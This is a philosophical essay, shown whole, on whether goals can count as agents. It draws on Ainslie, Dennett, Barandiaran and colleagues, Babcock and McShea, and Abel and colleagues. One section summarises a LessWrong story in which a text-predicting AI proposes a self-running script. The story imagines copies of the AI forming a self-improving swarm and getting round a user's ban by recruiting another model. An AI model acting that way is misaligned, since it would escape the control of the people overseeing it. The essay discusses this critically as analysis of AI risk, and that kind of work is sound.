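What people call willpower works without such devices, and Ainslie thinks hyperbolic discounting explains how. If Cheever's choice between 50 and 100 recurs every ten days, he can decide, on the day before the first smaller reward, to treat that choice and the next three as one. The four smaller rewards are then worth 25 + 4.17 + 2.27 + 1.56, or about 33.0, and the four larger ones are worth 20 + 6.67 + 4.00 + 2.86, or about 33.5, so he prefers to wait. He would have taken the smaller reward if he had considered only the first choice. Grouping would make no difference with exponential discounting,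 because the two rewards in each pair would keep the same ratio of values.

Cheever's total would be even higher, about 38.5, if he took the smaller reward today and the larger one on the next three occasions. But he knows that in ten days he will face the same figures and can again argue for making an exception just this once. Ainslie compares this to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by betraying the others, but all do worse if they all betray than if none do. Here the parties are Cheever today and Cheever on later occasions. If he believes that one lapse will lead to others, he can't expect to get the 38.5, so he has a reason to hold out. According to Ainslie, this also explains why willpower can make people compulsive, since someone who treats every exception as a precedent cannot easily allow himself a reasonable one.

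In Ainslie's view, nobody directs this process. He regards the ego as a product of an internal marketplace, just as Adam Smith's invisible hand is a product of trade, and the will as a bargaining situation like that between nations. He argues that a separate organ of willpower would need a way to decide when to oppose the strongest motive, and that theories proposing such an organ do not explain how it decides.

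The bargaining is believable because Cheever in the morning and Cheever in the afternoon can both remember last week, predict the rest of the day and find the whisky. But these are the abilities of a whole man at two different times. When the wish to work is dominant, he plans how to satisfy it, and when it is not, there is no sign that the wish goes on planning without him. Ainslie's account therefore gives good reason to think of a person as a series of agents with conflicting preferences, but less reason to think of each preference as an agent.

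### Goals that make treaties

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed that we understand agents of any size as coalitions of smaller agents with their own goals. On this account, a person would be something like a coalition of her motives. Conflict between motives would be normal, and we would need to explain how a person achieves a single consistent goal.

TsviBT's blog post *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (2023) sets out a related argument that any powerful mind would have to be such a coalition. It attributes versions of the argument, with much uncertainty, to several people, including "Richard Ngo (kinda)". A *Leviathan* is a coalition of agents that agree on a contract and enforce it, and a cosmopolitan one keeps admitting new kinds of member. The argument begins with a mind that contains several *goal-pursuits*. Each would be more successful if the mind understood more, but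 new understanding brings new goal-pursuits. The existing ones therefore offer to share what they understand with each newcomer if it does the same, and threaten to destroy it if it tries to take over the mind. The newcomer accepts because the coalition is stronger, and the mind never settles on one fixed goal.

This argument is an *enthymeme*, meaning it leaves a premise unstated. The premise is that one cannot acquire new understanding without acquiring new values. New understanding sometimes brings new values. A mason who studies geometry to build a better vault may come to love geometry for its own sake and neglect the vault.

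TsviBT objects that the argument treats goal-pursuits as little people. To make the deal, the mason's love of geometry would have to understand an offer, believe a threat, predict what his other goals would do, and keep its side of the agreement. It would also have to be separate enough from those goals to lose something if they took control. TsviBT adds other requirements, such as a general grasp of why understanding is worth having. An ordinary liking for geometry meets hardly any of these requirements.

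If the new goal-pursuits are agents, then the older ones, being agents too, could presumably acquire the same understanding and would not need to give up any control. There would also be a regress, since one would have to explain how the agents themselves got their understanding. If the new goal-pursuits are not agents, talk of threats and trade does not apply to them. A mind might still change its goals as it learned, but that change would need a different explanation. TsviBT admits that goal-pursuits might be something in between and asks whether some form of the argument could then work.

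People trade expertise all the time, which seems to count against the claim that agents acquire understanding for themselves. A king who wants a cathedral hires a mason instead of spending ten years learning to cut stone. TsviBT answers that human skull size is fixed, so a person can learn only so much, and the main way to get many new ideas is to have many people. A mind that could keep growing would not have this limitation. Perhaps no mind can grow without limit, in which case trade might still be worthwhile. But there is even less need for trade between goals within one mind. Once the mason has learned geometry, he can use it for the vault, for his accounts or to impress the bishop, and none of these goals has to get it from another.

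The objection is much weaker against Ainslie. The bargaining he describes requires someone who can foresee a temptation and recognise a precedent, and Cheever can do both.

### Search and selection

The claim that goals look for carriers suggests *search*, which means comparing options before acting and taking the one expected to serve the goal. The evidence about memes mostly concerns *selection*, in which variants become more common because they last longer or people copy them more, and nothing compares the options in advance. Both can produce the same result, so we cannot tell from the result alone which one occurred.

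A small model shows how little is required for selection to favor one goal over another. Suppose a tenth of the towns in a region aim to build a cathedral with a spire, and the rest aim to build one with a dome. In each round, the spire goal spreads 1.2 times as well as the dome goal. The odds that a town has the spire goal start at 1 to 9 and are multiplied by 1.2 each round. The two goals are equally common after about 12 rounds. After 20 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2 to the 20th power, or about 38.3, which makes them about 4.26 to 1. The spire goal's share is then 4.26/5.26, or about 81%.

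The model consists of a starting share and a growth ratio. It contains no representation of a town, and no quantity in it depends on what happens later. If every bishop forbade spires from round 21, the shares in round 20 would be the same. Even so, someone who saw only the first and last maps might well say that the spire had conquered the region.

The ratio of 1.2 is still compatible with a good deal of thought. Perhaps the townspeople visited both kinds of building, discussed the cost and preferred the spire. Dennett insists on this point in his 1998 lecture, discussing the spread of snowmobiles among the Cree of northern Canada. Two anthropologists, Boone and Smith, had argued that if the Cree decided to adopt snowmobiles, the spread was not natural selection. Dennett thinks it was both a decision and natural selection. Horses spread quickly among Native Americans and became much rarer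 after the car arrived, because people with foresight were part of the horses' environment and their plans affected how many horses there were.

We can tell search from selection by checking whether the goal's route changes before any variant has failed. Consider a religious movement that recruits by preaching in the street, in a city that will ban street preaching next month. If selection alone is at work, the preachers carry on until arrests reduce their numbers, and the groups that happened to meet in private houses become a larger share of the movement. If search is at work, the preachers move indoors before the first arrest, because something has compared the two routes and expects one of them to close.

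A single change of this kind could be luck, since variants arise all the time and one may happen to suit a future obstacle. It would be more convincing if the movement adapted in advance to several different new obstacles. Some ideas include ready-made defences that only look like foresight. In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, Dennett mentions conspiracy theories, whose believers can answer that the lack of evidence shows how powerful the conspiracy is. This answer is available before any particular sceptic objects, but it may be common only because versions of the theory without it lost their believers long ago.

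Even a clear case of search would not show who was searching. In the city, the searcher was probably an organiser who had read about the ban in a newspaper. Cheever also changes his route in advance when he pours away the whisky at breakfast, and he is the one who compares the options. Evidence that the goal itself searches would have to be an adjustment that anticipated a new obstacle and that no carrier, or group of carriers, had worked out. Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore describe no such case.

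Dawkins says that genes and memes have no foresight, while human beings can simulate the future in imagination. He infers that a simple replicator cannot give up a short-term advantage, even when doing so would benefit it in the long run, but that people can agree to do so. This difference could be checked. If a belief spreads fastest in a version that ruins its believers, selection may favour that version until hardly any believers are left, whereas an agent that wanted the belief to last would try to moderate it.

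### The cost of a shorthand

The argument about search does not refute Dawkins, since he denies that memes have foresight. He treats the language of purpose as shorthand. When he says that genes are trying to increase their numbers, he means that the genes whose effects we see tend to be those that behave in ways that increase their numbers, and he proposes to speak of memes in the same way. He also quotes with approval a colleague's remark that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically but technically", but that remark is about whether memes are alive, and they could literally be alive without having purposes, just as a virus can literally be a parasite without having any.

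The shorthand can be useful. It led Hofhuis and Boudry to consider that the witch trials might have benefited no human. Travers, in *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, recommends reassigning agency as a mental exercise, and treats agency in general as a way of talking. He distinguishes *splitting*, which divides one agent into several, as Ainslie does, from *crosscutting*, which finds interests that run across many individuals, as Dawkins does. Travers reports that he can dismiss a distraction more easily if he imagines it as an agent, perhaps because people are so practiced at refusing one another. He also warns that splitting may fragment a person further, and that crosscutting attracts cranks who believe they have found the secret to how the world works.

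The shorthand seems to explain more than its literal translation does. "The spire wanted our town" sounds like an explanation of what happened in our town. Translated, it means only that the goals we see around us tend to be those that spread well. That generalization about many towns and many goals can be true even if our own town chose a spire for another reason, such as that the bishop's brother sold slate.

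People can also easily mistake the shorthand for a discovery. Dennett concedes in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* that, from the meme's point of view, saying an idea spread because it was a good replicator is a tautology. He thinks the theory is useful only where an idea spreads although people judge it false or ugly, or fails to spread although they judge it true or beautiful. Even there, one has to explain what made the idea a good replicator, as Dawkins does with his hissing consonants, and saying that it spread because it serves itself does not explain this.

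The most practical problem with this view is that people may look for the wrong kind of opponent. A health official who believes that a false rumour is defending itself may expect the rumour to react to her next announcement before anyone has heard the announcement. She would do better to find out who repeats the rumour, to whom, and what they gain from it. If a company is paying for the rumour, she may overlook the company, which is the only party planning ahead.

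Dawkins's article in Time gives an example that is easy to describe both in shorthand and in full. As a boy, Dawkins started a craze for making Chinese junks at his boarding school. His father had learned to make them during an almost identical craze that the matron had started at the same school 25 years earlier. In shorthand, the junk survived outside the school for 25 years and then got back in. In full, a man remembered something he had learned as a child and showed it to his son, who showed it to his friends.

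## The view that a goal is only a part of an agent

In the craze for junks, people did all the work and the goal of making a junk did none. Many writers on agency would generalise from this, because they think of an agent as a whole with several parts or capacities, of which a goal is at most one. On their view, calling a goal an agent mistakes a part for the whole. Mele made the same objection when he replied to Velleman that a desire cannot be the agent. We can make this objection more precise by listing what an agent needs and checking which of those things a goal has by itself.

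### Four features and a cup of tea

In *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name four features they generally expect an agent to have, and illustrate them with a woman making tea. Her *goal* is to have a cup of tea. Her hands and legs give her *implementation capacity*, the ability to act in the world. Her *situational awareness* is her knowledge of where she is, where the kettle is and what making tea involves. Her *planning capacity* lets her choose actions that further the goal, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on. These features may be tangled together in a real person, and there may be better ways to divide agency up, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think an effective agent must have all four in some form.

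Suppose we consider the goal without the woman. Its content, that she has a cup of tea, has no means of acting. It contains no information about the kettle, and would be the same in a house without one. It doesn't choose between going downstairs and asking someone else to go. It also doesn't meet the remaining requirement on the list, having a goal, because it is itself the goal that the woman has.

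The goal state is a slightly better candidate for an agent. The pattern of brain activity that encodes her wish for tea can help to move her legs. But it does so through nerves and muscles that serve all her other wishes too, and she would still know where the kettle was if she wanted a hot-water bottle instead. If the "goal state" were widened to include this knowledge, the planning and the control of her legs, the result might well be an agent, but it would include most of the woman.

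Marvin Minsky similarly separates a goal from the parts that pursue it in *Difference-Engines*, a section of his book on how minds might arise from simpler parts. A difference-engine contains a description of a desired situation, which is its goal, and subagents that each respond to some difference between that situation and the actual one by acting to reduce it. Minsky adds that ambition, frustration and disappointment come from the interaction of the many parts of the mind that pursue our goals, and are not really aspects of the goals themselves.

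People already obtain some of the four features from one another. In the examples that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give, a client with her own goals may ask a coach for a plan, and a patient may rely on a doctor to diagnose the problem and recommend a treatment. An employer gives a web designer a brief and leaves the designer to handle any problems. The executor of a will has the most to do, because the dead person contributes only goals. If the will leaves a piano to a niece, she does not receive it until the executor reads the will, finds her address, hires a van and works out how to get the piano down the stairs. The goal has outlasted its owner, but it played no part in finding the executor, whom the dead person had probably named.

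Plans can also come from something that has no goal of its own. Google Maps can plan a driver's route to a hospital without wanting the driver to get there. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are less sure about more powerful planners, because it may be hard to build one without accidentally including something goal-directed. A commenter on their post raises another difficulty, that knowledge suited to one goal may be of little use for another. Agents also make plans to improve their own knowledge, so parts that have developed together will probably work better than parts assembled at random. This makes it harder to remove a goal cleanly from an agent, but it is no reason to think that the goal could do the work of the other parts.

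### Three conditions for a minimal agent

A critic might object that the tea-drinker sets too high a standard. Some philosophers and biologists count bacteria as agents, though bacteria do not make plans in any ordinary sense. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde offer a definition for such simple cases in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions from this idea and consider all three necessary and together sufficient.

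The *individuality* condition requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp as a "workplace", but only the observer's interest makes them one thing. A living cell, by contrast, produces the membrane that encloses it and the chemistry that maintains the membrane.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is harder to define than it sounds. We cannot simply ask whether the system provides the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. Statistical measures of influence also run into trouble, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it look much the same on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state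 of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern how each affects the other. Two equations describe how the states change over time:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

The first two equations treat both sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a third, Δp = H(S), where p stands for some of the conditions in Q. It means that the agent's own state changes those conditions for a certain period. When the diver tenses her legs and jumps, she exchanges an interaction with solid ground for one with air and gravity. Gravity then causes most of her movement, but she brought about that interaction by jumping.

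The *normativity* condition requires the interaction to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, whereas a bacterium can fail to find food, and it matters to the bacterium's survival. In such minimal cases, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. They apply all three conditions to five examples:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
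|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The goal content "a finished cathedral stands on this site" fails the individuality condition. It is not made of processes, so it has no boundary to maintain and nothing to repair. It also fails the asymmetry condition, because only masons, carters and the weather change the site. Success and failure are always relative to some goal or norm, but the normativity condition requires a system that produces a standard and then meets or misses it. The cathedral goal is the standard itself, so if the money runs out with the nave half built, the failure is the bishop's and the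 masons' rather than the goal's.

A goal state in a mason's brain consists of processes, which meets part of the definition of an agent. The full definition requires a network in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network must also change how it interacts with its environment in ways that help to maintain it. The mason meets this definition, but his intention to build a tower depends on the rest of his brain and does little to keep his brain alive, apart from earning him a living.

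Barandiaran and colleagues also insist that an agent drives itself as a whole. A subsystem that regulated the rest by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest was in, would amount to an external constraint on the system. If the mason's intention regulated him in this way, he would be less of an agent than we thought, and the intention would still have to meet the three conditions before it could count as the agent in his place.

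The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the definition as requiring metabolism, but the paper treats life as sufficient for agency without being necessary, and allows that habits or loops of sensing and movement might form self-sustaining networks. A self-maintaining habit, such as the loop of back pain and stiffness, could then be an individual with a norm of its own. To be an agent, it would also have to adjust its interactions with its surroundings in order to keep going. Even then, the agent would be the whole pattern of activity, and any state that encoded its goal would be only one part of that pattern.

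### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo proposed a more demanding list in 2020, well suited to asking how much of an agent an AI system is. He describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
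- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choice is sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- *Coherence*: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo does not claim the list is complete or precise. He thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Most animals have self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence to varying degrees.

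Ngo's list covers what a system can do in pursuit of its goals, and he treats the goals themselves as a separate matter. Two systems could have all six traits to the same high degree, one with the goal of gaining power over people and the other with the goal of remaining subordinate to them. On this view they would be equally agentic, because the traits determine how much agency a system has, but they would behave very differently because their goals direct that agency toward different ends.

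### Direction from outside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea defend *field theory*, which holds that a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure around it, the field, directs it. The three lists describe what an agent has, so they naturally suggest instead that its direction comes from inside. Babcock and McShea recognise goal-directed behaviour by two signs taken from the philosopher Ernest Nagel: *persistence*, the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, the tendency to find that path from different starting points.

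Babcock and McShea give the example of a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung and needs to get it away from the pile before another beetle steals it. The beetle keeps to its course over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light from the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not navigate away from the pile. A beetle also needs its eyes, nerves and legs, but Babcock and McShea argue that its nervous system has no information of its own about which way to go, and that a route fixed inside it would be useless after the first bad stumble.

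In field theory, the sky directs the beetle, but Babcock and McShea say there is no need to ascribe desires or intentions to light. If sunlight were pursuing a goal through the beetle, it would need a separate goal for the sunflowers it also turns. The light is also distinct from the beetle's goal content, which is getting away from the pile. Field theory therefore places the source of the beetle's direction outside the carrier without making either the source or the goal an agent.

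On this view, a system acts as an agent only when the directing field and the thing it directs are both inside the system. Suppose a rip current carries one swimmer out to sea, while another swims out to escape the noise of some children. Both move away from the shore in a goal-directed way, but only the second acts as an agent, because her own wish for quiet directs her muscles. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, McShea suggests that a human motive is a large-scale pattern of neural activity that governs smaller-scale activity within it, such as that involved in moving and talking. On this account the motive directs something, but the swimmer is the agent because both the motive and what it directs are parts of her.

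Levin, the other speaker in that conversation, mentions a way to separate a target from the effort to reach it. He describes a loop in which tissue compares its current state with a target and produces stress in proportion to the error, and the stress leads it to adjust. According to Levin, anti-anxiety drugs can cut this loop in embryos and regenerating organs, so the tissue still measures the error but puts less effort into reducing it. If he is right, the target and the effort are different components. Someone who identified the agent with the target would have to say that the drug leaves the agent intact but takes away much of what it does.

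Field theory leaves some room for small agents. In *Agency as Internal Control*, agency comes in degrees, which depend roughly on how many fields a system contains and how deeply they are nested. On this account, even a hurricane has some agency, because its rotating air directs the eye and the eye wall within it. By the same reasoning, a motive with enough internal structure might have a little agency, although Babcock and McShea do not draw this conclusion. A goal content has no internal fields, so it would have no agency.

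The theory also separates agency from goal-directedness. A bacterium in a food gradient tends to move towards the food. Outside the gradient it wanders aimlessly, and Babcock and McShea say it then has *more* agency, because nothing outside is controlling its path. They accept that it will starve if it stays there, and say that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their environment. Many people will find it hard to believe that a wandering bacterium is more of an agent than one moving towards food. But if Babcock and McShea are right, a system can gain agency by losing its direction, which would be very odd if the goal were the agent.

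### Optimisation that produces agents

Pursuing a goal often creates new agents, which can make the goal seem to recruit them. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a LessWrong post, offers a different explanation through a story about a very capable program that only predicts text. The program has no wants, keeps no memories from one answer to the next and can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When he asks for a better way, it gives him a short script to run. The script would prompt the program for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run the code.

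The script is a crude agent, with a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. In the story, the user reads it and sensibly decides not to run it. The post considers what might have happened if he had. The script might have crashed or ordered a ridiculous number of paperclips. More alarmingly, one copy of the program might have detected that the copies were poorly coordinated and written code to fix this. Further copies could have improved on that code, until a swarm of programs was improving itself and shutting down its less organised branches.

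The text predictor suggested the script because its training had made it good at producing answers that work, and agents are often an effective way of getting things done. It did not want paperclips or want to become an agent. The post concludes that the danger comes from strong optimisation, which puts dangerous means within reach, including agents. In the comments, its writer adds that agenthood is mainly a way to use power rather than a source of it. A dog, for example, has goals and acts on them, but that does not make it dangerous.

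This gives us another way to think about goals that seem to find carriers. The goal of getting lots of paperclips by tomorrow is a line of text. A weaker program could receive the same line and only ever suggest shops. The two programs differ in how well they optimise, so the goal cannot explain why only one of them produces an agent. The goal does affect which answers are better, but the program has to find them, much as someone looking for the cheapest kettle has to compare the prices herself.

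It is less obvious exactly what does the searching in the story. According to the post, search happens in the training that produced the program and in the scripts that follow from its answer. The answer itself may be closer to a well-trained reflex. In any case, the line about paperclips does not compare options. The optimisation built the swarm, though someone who saw only the request and the later swarm could easily conclude that the goal had built it.

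If the optimiser is responsible, deleting the script will not prevent the next one. A rule against agents may not help much either. In the post, when the user forbids the program to call itself, the program suggests getting another model to write the code. An optimiser can also produce agents that do not share its objective. The post's example is evolution, which favoured genes that spread and produced human beings who may one day explore the stars for reasons of their own. If a goal built agents to serve itself, we would expect them to be more likely to share that goal.

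One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objects that it reads more like a story than an argument, and that it separates planning from acting too neatly, since agents have to think while they carry out their plans. Another points out that many highly optimised results are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. The post's writer agrees that optimisation is safe in a sufficiently narrow domain, such as a numerical method for finding where a function equals zero. Optimisation therefore does not always lead to agents, but it seems likely to when the available options include agents and the task is one that agents are good at.

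### The regress

The view that *every* agent's goals are agents faces a separate problem if every agent has at least one goal. The mason is an agent, so he has a goal, g1. If g1 is an agent, it has a goal, g2, which must also be an agent with a goal, g3, and so on without end. The mason would therefore need infinitely many agents to have one intention.

An endless series can be consistent, as the series of whole numbers is. But if goals are states in a brain, this series will run out of room. If each goal state is half as wide as the agent that contains it, and the brain is 15 centimetres across, the goal state after about thirty steps would be as wide as an atom, and infinitely many agents would still have to fit inside it.

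If goals are contents, they take up no space, but it is unclear what goal a content could have. The obvious answer is that the content "a finished cathedral stands here" has the goal of coming true. That goal is met in the same circumstances as the original one. Giving that goal a goal of its own, and so on, only produces longer descriptions of the same condition, which add nothing to the claim that somebody wants a cathedral.

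The regress also leaves the mason's agency unexplained, since g1 would be an agent partly because g2 is one, g2 partly because g3 is, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a similar regress about observers. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer distinguishes it from its surroundings, something must make the observer an individual too, and a second observer would raise the same question. They end the regress with organisms, which distinguish themselves from their surroundings without an observer.

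One way out is to make the agents simpler at each level until none is left. ricraz, in *ricraz's shortform*, connects Minsky's picture of the mind with *shard theory*, which explains a person's values through many smaller influences on her decisions, called shards. The original account of the theory estimated that most shards are optimisers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. ricraz thinks the real value of the idea is that it lets us describe a gradual spectrum from simple rules of thumb to agents, and ask how the rules combine into agents. This is a sensible way to explain a complicated agent, but it gives up the claim that all goals are agents. Somewhere near the bottom, an agent, or something very like one, has a goal that is not an agent, as a thermostat has its setting.

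A defender could reply that agency shrinks at each level but never disappears. If each goal had half as much agency as the agent it belonged to, the goal ten levels down would still have 1/1,024 as much as the mason. But the number of levels would remain infinite, and "agent" would now apply to almost anything. A defender could also drop the assumption that every agent has a goal, perhaps citing Babcock and McShea's aimless bacterium. The regress would then stop at a goal that is an agent but wants nothing, and such a goal could hardly be looking for a body.

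Every goal could be an agent without an endless series if two agents were each other's goals. Mutual dependence can be unproblematic, as when the processes in a cell keep one another going. But those processes don't have to be agents already, because agency belongs to the network they form. If each of the two goals were an agent only because the other was, neither would have any agency to contribute.

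A smaller circle is possible if an agent can be its own goal. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." On this view, a bacterium's goal is that it continue to exist, which is a condition about an agent and not itself an agent. One might loosely say that the bacterium is its own goal, but this would not help with the mason, whose goal is a building.

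It is much simpler to drop the requirement that an agent's goals be agents. The mason can then have an ordinary intention, and the series never begins. Writers who attribute agency to only some thoughts, patterns or motives can accept this, but they need to explain why some goals are agents and others are not.

### The reply from dependence

Those who think that some goals are agents have a good reply to the objection that a goal can do nothing without a carrier. Human agents cannot do much by themselves either, so if depending on something else ruled out agency, there would be no agents. A mason depends on air, bread, tools, a language that other people taught him and a bishop who pays his wages. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that agents may depend heavily on other agents for their development and evolution.

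The kitten can depend on its mother and still be an agent. The definition applies to one interaction at a time, so the kitten is not the agent while its mother warms it, but it can become one a minute later by crawling towards her, because it is then doing something. To show that a goal is an agent, one would need an interaction in which the goal does something. When the master mason dies, the bishop looks for a replacement, and it is hard to say what the goal contributes except a description of the job.

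A defender might answer that people's parts also do everything for them. In the conversation published by Thoughtforms Life, McShea says that no experiment on a single cell could recover his memory of a childhood cat, since the memory exists only in the pattern formed by thousands or millions of cells. Levin thinks this is probably right, but he has some doubt because small pieces of transplanted tissue sometimes push a whole animal towards a different anatomy. If McShea is right, he remembers the cat although none of his cells does, and he acts although his cells do all the physical work. Perhaps the cathedral goal can also act, even though the masons do all the work.

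This argument is much better than pointing out that everyone needs food. But McShea's cells are parts of McShea, whereas the masons are not parts of the condition that a finished cathedral stands on this site. That condition would be the same if they had never been born. For the comparison to work, the masons, the bishop, the drawings and the money would all have to be parts of the supposed agent. Such an agent may exist, and it may survive the loss of any one of its members, but it would be the cathedral project, and the finished cathedral would be its goal.

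## The view that agency depends on who is describing

One observer might call the cathedral project an agent, while another reserves the word for the bishop and the masons. Both could predict the same walls in the same order. On this view, they differ only in how they describe the work, and whether a goal is an agent has no answer until somebody chooses a way of describing it. The view usually starts from Dennett's intentional stance, although Dennett also thought that a good description picks out something real.

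### Predicting by beliefs and desires

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) compared three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* relies on the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This stance fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and one then has to use the physical stance.

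Taking the intentional stance toward a thing means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume that it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A mason who has worked all winter beside a cracked pier presumably knows about the crack and does not want to be crushed, so one can predict, without examining his brain, that he will probably eat his lunch somewhere else.

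For Dennett, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He applies the strategy to a clam that stays shut while it believes danger is near, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He also mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by assuming that lightning wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it behaves rationally.

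*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the *unity condition*, which allows talk of beliefs and desires only when such talk unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. This would exclude thermostats, presumably because a single mechanism already accounts for everything they do. Attributing beliefs and desires to the cathedral goal comes closer to meeting the condition, since it unites cutting limestone, begging for money and feeding oxen. But we can unite these activities equally well by saying that the quarrymen, the bishop and the carters share a goal.

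### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls such a pattern real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, even if no one has noticed the pattern or thought of the description. For example, listing the dots in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, a message that describes the bars and lists the exceptions can be much shorter.

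His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are, and go off otherwise. This rule is enough to predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, such cells can form a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognises the chess player can predict its next move by working out which move is best, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. The shortcut is risky because the program may play badly, or debris on the grid may break the computer. But it avoids an enormous amount of calculation, and it would be impossible if the cells were changing at random.

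In a passage from *True Believers* that appears on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that patterns in human affairs impose themselves "with great vigor", absorbing physical disturbances that might as well be random. The cathedral still rises after a flood, a fire and the deaths of three master masons. Dennett describes these patterns in terms of the beliefs, desires and intentions of rational agents, here the people building the cathedral, so the example does not show a goal acting for itself.

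*Real Patterns* also defends the causal power of meaning. A sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means will alter the crowd more than changing its colour. Similarly, if the bishop orders a barn instead of a cathedral, the same masons will build something different. The content of a goal can therefore affect what happens. But the sign works only on people who can read it and want lunch, and we would not normally call its meaning an agent.

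Dennett accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same person. They may both predict her well over many years while disagreeing about some important decisions, each treating their own failed predictions as noise. If neither does better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs. He still considers an interpretation wrong if it needs increasingly far-fetched excuses.

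### Where a frame comes in

David Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four properties of an agent, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that for each property, someone has to make a choice before we can say whether a system has it. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

Judging *individuality* requires choosing where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning program, we can draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice affects things such as which course of action is best.

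An agent must also be the source of its action, as a bird flapping its wings seems to be and a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues tried to make this idea precise with causal models, which represent how variables influence one another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts their informal definition of an agent as something that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. For example, a mason who learned that frost ruins fresh mortar would wait for spring. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model identifies an agent depends on which variables it includes. A model that includes only the bishop's orders and the height of the wall leaves out the mason's decision, so it can't identify the mason as an agent.

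On *normativity*, Abel and colleagues observe that we can credit a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° with the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Since many goals fit the same behaviour, we need a principle for deciding which are meaningful, such as simplicity or Dennett's test of usefulness.

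*Adaptivity* means that what a system does depends on what happens to it. Suppose a program always turns left at a red square and right at a blue one. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because its rule never does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They say their argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but leave open whether a principle such as predictive power could select one. If it could, the choice would no longer be arbitrary. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that a living cell draws its own boundary.

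Even if agency always depends on a frame, a question about it can have a definite answer once we choose one. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are true. We could construct a frame in which the cathedral goal is an agent by drawing a boundary around the relevant brain states of every mason over a hundred and fifty years and counting any change of carrier as adaptation. We could then reasonably ask whether this frame helps us predict anything.

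### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of question into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it acts to achieve. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour, is

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

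where A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description and D is its probability under the device description. Both are averages over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how likely each was beforehand.

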